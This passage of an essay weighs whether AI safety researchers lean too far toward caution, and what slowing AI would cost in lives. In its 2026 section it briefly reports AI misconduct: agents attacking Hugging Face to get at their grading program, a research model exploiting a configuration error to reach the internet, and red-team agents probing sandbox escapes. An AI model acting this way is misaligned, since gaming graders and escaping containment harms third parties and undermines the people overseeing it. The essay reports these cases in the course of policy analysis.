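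A reader replied that only a minority expects alignment to be easy, and that nobody knows how hard it will be. The author accepted this and said that a researcher shouldn't let her own hunch settle her overall view. She should still give easy alignment a substantial probability, the author said, because if alignment is easy, cooperation and good government could matter more than a desperate technical effort. The researcher in the story had evidently kept talking about his doubts despite the replies, so his case is clearer evidence that doubters are discouraged than that they fall silent.

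Matthew Barnett, the co-founder of Mechanize, reported a harsher reaction, writing that a prominent member of the effective altruist community had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI startup. He offered this as slight evidence that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other principles did, although it rested on uncertain factual assumptions. He still considered himself an effective altruist because he supported using evidence to do good and giving equal weight to foreigners and animals.

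The argument that followed only partly fits his description. Several members thought the insult unreasonable, and some said that campaigners for a pause were on the movement's fringe. Others objected to his actions rather than his opinions. Barnett had worked at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI with money from donors interested in safety, and they feared he would use what he had learned there to speed AI up. He answered that he had never diverted such money and that his company would make no meaningful use of his earlier work. One person found his defence unpersuasive but asked readers not to vote it down, because it deserved a hearing. Another member pointed out that Barnett had argued openly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Many people had evidently tolerated his opinion, and some lost patience when he acted on it.

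Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for anything else. To find out whether slowing AI has become a sacred value, a survey could ask safety researchers how low the risk would have to be, or how many lives faster progress would have to save, before they opposed a pause. Most people can answer such a question about speed limits. If many researchers refused to name any figure, Barnett's word would fit. A majority in favour of a pause doesn't show this, since people can strongly support a policy and still be willing to trade it for something else.

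AE Studio has the most useful data on social pressure because it asked people both for their own opinions and for those they expected from their community. The alignment researchers it surveyed thought most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, but most did not. They also wrongly expected colleagues to see safety work and work on more powerful AI as incompatible, and underestimated how hopeful colleagues were about progress on alignment. A researcher who believes everyone around her is more alarmed than she is may keep her doubts to herself, and her silence then helps to mislead her colleagues about what others in the field think.

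Only about a quarter of the effective altruists surveyed agreed that the movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, although they had predicted that more than 40 percent would. They also expected the community to rate AI risk much more highly than they did themselves. Part of that second gap could come from the survey's design. AE Studio asked people to predict the views of the whole community, but this sample left out technical alignment researchers, who would surely have rated AI risk higher. AE Studio also didn't ask whether people hid their views, and members could misjudge each other just because the most worried people write the most posts.

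### Saving, children and rest

If people in AI safety gave little weight to present goods, it might show in their own lives. Some do put ordinary life aside. In 2022 the rationalist writer Anna Salamon said that various people had told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". She wrote *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* to help people do this sanely (LessWrong Curated Podcast, 2022). Her first principle is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. A nurse can skip sleep for one night after a train crash, but if she skips it for a year she will be of no use to her patients.

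Others in the field give similar advice. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn’t help* tells readers to "settle in for the long war", look after their own needs and embrace what is good about life. A reader asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that AI catastrophe was very near. The reply was that people who think they are working on that possibility may just be panicking, and rejecting useful work because it would take too long. That could easily be true of some of them, but a policy adviser who expects a decision next month has a good reason to cancel her holiday.

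Expecting to have little time left can also make people live too much in the present. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* says that this can lead to wasted money, regretted sex and too many drunken nights. Living this way can also hide opportunities that take years to produce results. The author prefers to keep believing that there will always be next year, partly to guard against impulsive choices.

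Retirement savings raise the same problem. Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls that staff at RAND, the research organisation that planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their pensions because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But he says a small though real risk of imminent catastrophe shouldn't radically change what most people do.

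Even a large risk of catastrophe changes the case for saving less than one might expect. Someone who plans to retire in 30 years and sees a 50 percent chance of dying in a catastrophe first should treat her savings as though they earned about 2.3 percentage points less each year. At Nikola Jurkovic's figure of two in three, the reduction is about 3.7 points. That might be a reason to save less, but someone who saves nothing and survives could be poor for decades. A future in which AI made everyone rich would weaken the case for saving in the same way as a catastrophe. Some people draw the opposite conclusion, such as a parent who expects human work to lose its value and wrote that they wanted to leave their children money and social standing, because it might become much harder to rise by effort. Older advice in *Taking AI Risk Seriously* assumes that people need a secure base before changing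 course. It urges those who find 10-to-20-year timelines plausible to take them more seriously if they are psychologically and financially ready.

The fullest account of family life comes from Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she compares today's parents to people who trained children as blacksmiths in 1750, when factories were on their way. She adds that 1750 would have been too early to stop teaching the trade, and that history is full of groups who wrongly expected the world to end. She doesn't want to expect a strange future and leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal one. That is partly why they go to school, and she also doubts they would be happier without it.

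Wise doesn't think the danger makes it wrong to have children. A reasonably happy life seems to her better than none, even if it is short, and her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer. Her reasoning assumes that the worst outcome is death rather than torture, and she admits she hasn't thought through the case of torture. She also writes that it would be "corrosive" if giving up children became a sign of true dedication to the work. This is close to Achiam's concern about how alignment researchers live, though Wise warns against such a norm without saying how common it is.

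Wise's expectations have led her to give present goods more weight at home. She tries to live as though life might be short, with more hugs, fun and travel, even when travel means missing school. She quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if the atomic bomb came, people should be doing "sensible and human things" such as working, playing tennis or bathing the children. Wise thinks he left out trying to stop the bomb. A reader wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings would have thought of Lewis's advice.

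Wise's choices suggest that concern about catastrophe and love of ordinary life often go together. A mother who thinks her children may have only ten more years has a stronger reason than most to take them to the sea, and also to want someone to prevent the disaster. Her family is only one case, but *New York* magazine found enough parents with similar worries for a feature, *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025), which opens with Wise and describes both "doomers and bloomers" preparing their children for AI. People who write publicly about such choices are probably more reflective than their colleagues, and AE Studio's report gives no figures on savings, children or hours of work. It is therefore still unclear whether alignment researchers live as unusually as Achiam supposes.

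### Why a biased origin doesn't make a belief false

Suppose an anxious man checks his kitchen for gas leaks every night. His anxiety explains why he checks, but if he smells gas one night, there may well be a leak, and his wife should go and smell for herself. Similarly, a researcher might take up AI safety because she is fearful or wants her friends' respect, and then write a correct proof that a safety method fails. Anyone competent can check the proof without knowing why she wrote it.

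Motives matter more when nobody can check the reasons for a claim. If a man tells his wife only that he has a bad feeling about the kitchen, and he has one every night, she learns almost nothing. Many estimates of existential risk are partly like this, because they depend on judgements that the people making them can't fully explain. If someone would have joined the field only if they thought the risk was high, their estimate of 33 percent adds little to what the arguments already show. Some people therefore give such estimates less weight and look more closely at experiments. Ignoring the estimates entirely would go too far, because the same person may know things about AI that others don't.

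Proving a bias wouldn't show how far to correct the estimate either. If worriers are twice as likely as others to join the field, its average estimate is probably higher than the average among all informed people, but informed people as a whole may still be wrong. Someone who halved every estimate to correct for the bias would need to know that the unbiased figure was half as large, which the personality surveys can't show.

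AI companies face pressures too, mostly in the other direction. People who think that building more powerful AI is unacceptably dangerous seldom apply for jobs building it. Those who do apply may own shares that will lose value if their company waits while a rival releases its product. An engineer whose shares would pay for her house if a launch goes ahead this spring, for example, has a strong reason to read an unclear test warning as a false alarm, and she may never notice that she has one. Customers add to the pressure. Achiam himself observed in April 2023 that the market "explicitly wants" to hand power to AI, because buyers want it to make complex decisions with little or no human supervision.

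Companies can also influence how everyone else thinks about safety. De and colleagues (2026) studied the language AI companies use and argue that safety can turn from a shared obligation into a strategic message, shaped by whoever has the resources to steer public understanding and regulation. Those resources are growing, and the industry-backed political fund Leading the Future claims to have raised $140 million, nearly twice the amount it has reported.

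Many safety researchers feel both kinds of pressure because they work for these companies. Three of McLean's 17 experts thought that the field was too close to the leading AI companies. Employees might want their own company to reach human-level AI first, and some had signed contracts that limited what they could say about the company, sometimes for life. Adam Gleave, one of the experts, wanted more independent voices, for example in universities. A researcher at an AI company may therefore exaggerate distant dangers to please her friends and play down her employer's mistakes to keep her job. Nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

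The critics have interests as well. Achiam worked for OpenAI when he wrote his thread, and Barnett's company exists to automate work. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, just as a high neuroticism score doesn't make a researcher wrong to fear extinction.

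## What slowing AI would cost, and what the field says it wants

Fearful or insular people can still ask for the right amount of caution. Whether people in AI safety are asking for the right amount depends on what they want to slow down and what everyone else would lose. Many say they favour new technology in general but make an exception for AI systems that could kill everyone.

### An exception for AI

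Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an AI pause, defends this exception in *The “technology” bucket error* (2023). To people who told her that everyone thinks their own time is different, she answers that "technology" covers controlled fire, ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses, which have too little in common for their overall record to show how AI will turn out. People who cite that record also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without obviously holding the world back. Elmore thinks advanced AI could just as well be called a weapon or an alien mind, and each label would lead to a different forecast.

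One reader agreed with most of this but thought that many people, perhaps most, are too gloomy about new technology and that this could affect how they see AI. The reader defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb like "lying is bad", which people should set aside only on strong evidence. Another reader replied that someone can expect AI to turn out well and still find the danger unacceptable. If AI has a 90 percent chance of bringing abundance and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it will probably continue the trend of new technology turning out well, but a 10 percent risk is too high when nobody could undo the mistake.

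A defender of the rule of thumb accepted that existential risk from AI was "way too high" and supported safety research and careful regulation. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the word "exception". One side used it to mean a technology that will probably do harm, while the other meant a technology whose worst outcome is bad enough to call for unusual care.

Another participant argued that nobody has built human-level AI, so people can judge it only by the record of technology as a whole. A wide category supplies more cases, but the answer depends on which category one chooses, which was also Scott Alexander's objection to Tyler Cowen. Researchers can also study how present AI systems behave, and they can learn more from that than from the history of older technologies such as the plough.

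### Whether regulators usually go too far

Matthew Barnett argues against the exception because he thinks governments overregulate most technologies and so would restrict AI heavily even if nobody in the AI safety field asked them to. He finds it hard to name one technology that is clearly underregulated today. Suppose the best delay for AI is one year and governments, left alone, would impose three. A campaigner who adds six months makes things worse, even though she is right that some delay is needed.

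A reader of Barnett's post offered synthetic biology and research that makes viruses more dangerous as counterexamples. The reader added AI itself, since a foreign government might steal a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The historical record is also more mixed than Barnett suggests. Although regulators may well have held back nuclear power for decades, they also allowed leaded petrol for decades. The strong response Barnett expected had not come in the United States by November 2026. The June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, and members of Congress were still arguing over a bill. A deadly accident could change that within weeks, so his forecast may yet come true.

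Barnett would also slow AI if he thought it dangerous enough. He writes that he probably wouldn't accept a cure for ageing that raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. He favours speed because he thinks the actual trade-off is much better than that. He expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because he thinks none would be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Much of his disagreement with the field is therefore about how AIs will behave, which no one can resolve by looking at the record of overregulation.

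### What each proposal would give up

People who want to "slow down AI" may mean a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in training the most capable models, or a slower release of models that companies have already trained. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing more capable AI, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. Adoption is slow in safety-critical areas such as medicine, so hospitals may take years to make good use of a model that companies can train in months.

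Under a ban on superintelligence, people would keep the AI they use now but forgo whatever only superintelligence could provide, which might be a cure for ageing or very little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed such a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Because their ban would be permanent, people who expect superintelligence to end most disease would give up far more under it than under any temporary measure.

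A pause in frontier training postpones everything later models would have done. But a hospital that has just bought a system for reading scans could keep improving how its doctors use it, and scientists could keep finding uses for the models they have. Most people might notice little difference in the first year, and the loss would come later, when better models reached them a year late.

Slower release means patients and businesses go without a finished product, while the company still has the model and may be using it to build the next one. Delaying release makes sense if the main danger is that criminals will misuse the model, but it protects much less against a model that escapes its developers' control before release.

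### Narrower tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he argues that people can have "(almost) everything humanity wants" without building AI that matches or exceeds them in every area. He would forbid systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and allow what he calls Tool AI.

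A tool in this sense has at most two of those features. A bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but can only bid. A small language model can discuss almost anything, but not very well. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but can only play Go. Systems that combine two features, such as a very capable general adviser that never acts alone, would need much more careful management. Aguirre wants developers to state the probability that a system will fail and justify that number, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. He hopes they will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a person can switch the system off.

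Aguirre thinks biologists and chemists with powerful tools could achieve a great deal in medicine without "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". If superintelligence has some great benefit that tools lack, he would wait until people can build it safely, since almost everyone would still get the benefit.

That last claim depends on the length of the wait. At 62 million deaths a year, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or one in 13 of those now alive. Nearly a quarter would die during a 30-year wait. Older people would be the most likely to miss out in either case. "Almost everyone" is accurate if the delay is short, or for any delay if future generations are counted too.

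How much medicine would lose without superintelligence depends on what slows medical research. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined AI as a virtual biologist that plans and directs research, rather than as a tool for analysing data. Häggström sums up the essay's central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If the main constraint is a shortage of talented researchers, using AI only as a tool would lose much of that speed. But a trial of a pill that might prevent dementia has to follow healthy people for years. If trials like this take up most of the time, even the million AI geniuses would have to wait for the results, and medicine would lose much less under Aguirre's plan. Amodei accepted that such limits exist, but expected very capable AI to find ways around many of them.

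The other difficulty is keeping AI tools from becoming autonomous. Joshua Achiam noticed in 2023 that customers pay more for a system that does a whole job unsupervised. Aguirre would let companies combine several components into a highly general and highly capable system, provided people oversee how the components work together. A company could make such a system faster by removing the people, but the result would be close to what he wants to forbid. He describes Tool AI as manageable only "probably, in principle".

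His plan would also preserve less of the familiar world than its name suggests. Even without human-level AI, he expects huge numbers of workers to lose their jobs over a period of years, and AI to tailor media to hold each person's attention. Many of Katja Grace's worries would still come true, though more slowly.

### The cost of a one-year pause

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and a pause delays it by exactly one year. The pause then costs 62 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion, so the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

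62 million / 8.2 billion = 0.76 percent,

or about three quarters of a percentage point.

Nobody expects AI to end all deaths on the day it arrives. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, 6.2 million people would die because of a one-year delay, and the pause would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.076 of a percentage point, or one chance in 1,300. The table expresses these figures as the share of the existing risk that a one-year pause would have to remove.

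| Risk of extinction without a pause | If AI would end all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | more than all of it | 15% |
| 1% | 76% | 7.6% |
| 3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| 33% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The median estimate of AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament was a 3 percent risk of AI catastrophe. At that level, if AI could end death, a one-year pause would be worthwhile only if the year's safety research removed at least a quarter of the risk. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the research would need to remove only a fortieth. At Scott Alexander's estimate of 33 percent, almost any pause that reduces the risk is worthwhile. At Achiam's estimate of one in a million, no pause is worthwhile in either case.

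Whether Ana and Ben should disagree about a five-year pause depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. If AI would end all deaths, the pause must reduce risk by more than 3.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. Ben expects a reduction of ten points, so he should support the pause, while Ana expects half a point, so she should oppose it. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.38 points, and Ana should support the pause too, even if her view of the risk hasn't changed.

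Slow adoption doesn't necessarily reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. If AI gradually reduced deaths to zero over the ten years after its arrival, a one-year delay would cause about 3 million extra deaths in the first year, about 6 million in each of the next nine, and another 3 million in the eleventh, which still adds up to 62 million. The delay would cause fewer deaths only if the obstacles to adoption shrank anyway during the pause, for example because hospitals used the year to modernise their records.

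Counting lives also treats every death alike, though most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would also kill children. Suppose AI prevents a tenth of deaths and gives each person it saves ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. A one-year pause would then break even in years of life if it lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 5,300. This adjustment matters only if lifespans stay ordinary, because if AI stopped ageing, the old would have as much future to lose as the young.

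The calculation favors a pause by assuming that it would work. A pause that let a careless government take the lead could raise the risk of catastrophe, adding to the deaths caused by the delay. The calculation also leaves out lost income and the pain that new medicines would have relieved. In favor of a pause, some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway, which at a 33 percent risk lowers the break-even figure by a third. People who value the familiar world would also count the extra year as a benefit.

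### What people in the field asked for in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that companies might soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing such research, but left open when those means should be used. One signatory wrote of "enormous" benefits, "from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos". Another warned that a badly designed system for setting the pace could make matters worse.

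Amodei opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing now. First, he says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it is helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get at the program that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

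He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability.

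If Amodei's medical forecast is right, and curing most major diseases would prevent half of all deaths, those two years of delay would result in about 62 million additional deaths. To prevent as many deaths in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about three quarters of a percentage point. That is a small reduction if the risk is 10 percent and two years would "greatly reduce" it, but an impossible one if the risk is half a percent.

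In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei had already answered the charge that people like him neglect benefits. He explained that he usually talked about risks because market forces would bring most of the benefits anyway, while people's choices could change the risks a great deal. That is a good reason to spend a career on safety, even for someone who cares just as much about cures. It doesn't help justify a slowdown, because a slowdown would delay the benefits the market would otherwise bring, and someone has to weigh that delay against the danger.

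On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants laws to slow it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists his five principles, which include independent tests, outside evaluators inside each company, and a regulator that could block the training of any model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. The laws would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. If superintelligence were four models away, four 90-day waits could delay it by up to a year, though companies could keep working with older models.

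In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries more about extinction than Amodei does, is frustrated by the essay's opening on AI's great potential. He complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that all will go well if everyone does their job. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei said yes, his objection to pausing would be mainly to losing a race with China, whereas a no would mean he was putting the benefits, or his confidence in safety work, ahead of the protection a worldwide pause could give.

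On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds people. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control, and say the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. Altman added on X that he loves technological acceleration but loves "people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI was thus asking for something close to Jan Kulveit's wish for a world that people can understand. Its proposal would protect less of the familiar world than Grace wants,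 because an AI only slightly cleverer than people could still do most of their jobs.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

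The episode is a partial answer to Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with extra time. In 11 days OpenAI found and closed several routes by which an AI could escape, but it didn't show that its models would no longer try to use such routes. Earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and they said they had not verified the company's repairs.

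Anthropic's delay affects its next frontier model, which doesn't exist yet. The company moved the model's pretraining, the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also began testing a rule that prohibits using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable during the first 14 days after its training.

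According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Both companies also kept selling their best models. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

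If every day of delay at these companies postponed the end of all death by a day, OpenAI's pause would have led to nearly 2 million deaths and Anthropic's six weeks to about 7 million. The true figures are surely far smaller, because rivals continue while one company waits. A pause by one company may therefore hardly change when cures arrive or how much danger the world faces. The company that waits bears most of the loss, which is why both companies want laws that bind their rivals too.

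### Opposition to slowing

Google has shown no sign of joining in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The "extra year or two" he hoped for in September is longer than the American lead over China. To get that time, the United States would need China to cooperate, or would have to hold it back by other means, such as limits on chip exports.

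Cooperation may be difficult. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports a mixed reception from policymakers elsewhere.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who would be able to shut it off. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposed limits apply to frontier models, which few newcomers can afford to train, so the immediate burden would fall on companies like Amodei's. But the cost of training a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, and a threshold that covers three companies today could cover hundreds in a few years unless the law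 raised it.

Others suspect the companies' motives. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the September proposals were a safety measure or a strategic retreat. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, and a reputation for safety may be worth a lot to it. A company that calls for everyone to slow down risks little, since it can keep going if nobody agrees. A company that delays its own model while Google releases four risks more, so the delay is better evidence that it means what it says.

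### Whether the field's wishes are unusual

Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's poll wanted to pause AI or slow it dramatically. AI researchers in general were more divided. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question was what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower pace, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. The 35 percent included only about 5 percent who chose "much slower", the answer closest to what most of the alignment researchers wanted.

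About 68 percent of those AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but few ruled out disaster. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Many people who build AI therefore expect great benefits and also worry seriously about catastrophe. The alignment researchers differ from them in how much they would slow AI down.

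The American public is more cautious than the AI researchers, and expects less from AI. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Seventeen percent of the adults expected a positive effect, compared with 56 percent of the experts. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent favoured developing it quickly with little regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and few people would object to the words "safe and controllable", so the poll probably overstates how many would accept a pause with serious drawbacks.

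None of these pollsters asked how many months people would wait for a cancer drug to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The polls also predate the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses of 2026, which may have changed many minds. They do suggest that alignment researchers who want to slow AI are unusual mainly among AI experts, and that much of the public agrees with them. But many of those Americans expect little good from AI, so they may think they would lose almost nothing from a pause, while an alignment researcher who expects AI to cure most diseases would expect to lose more.
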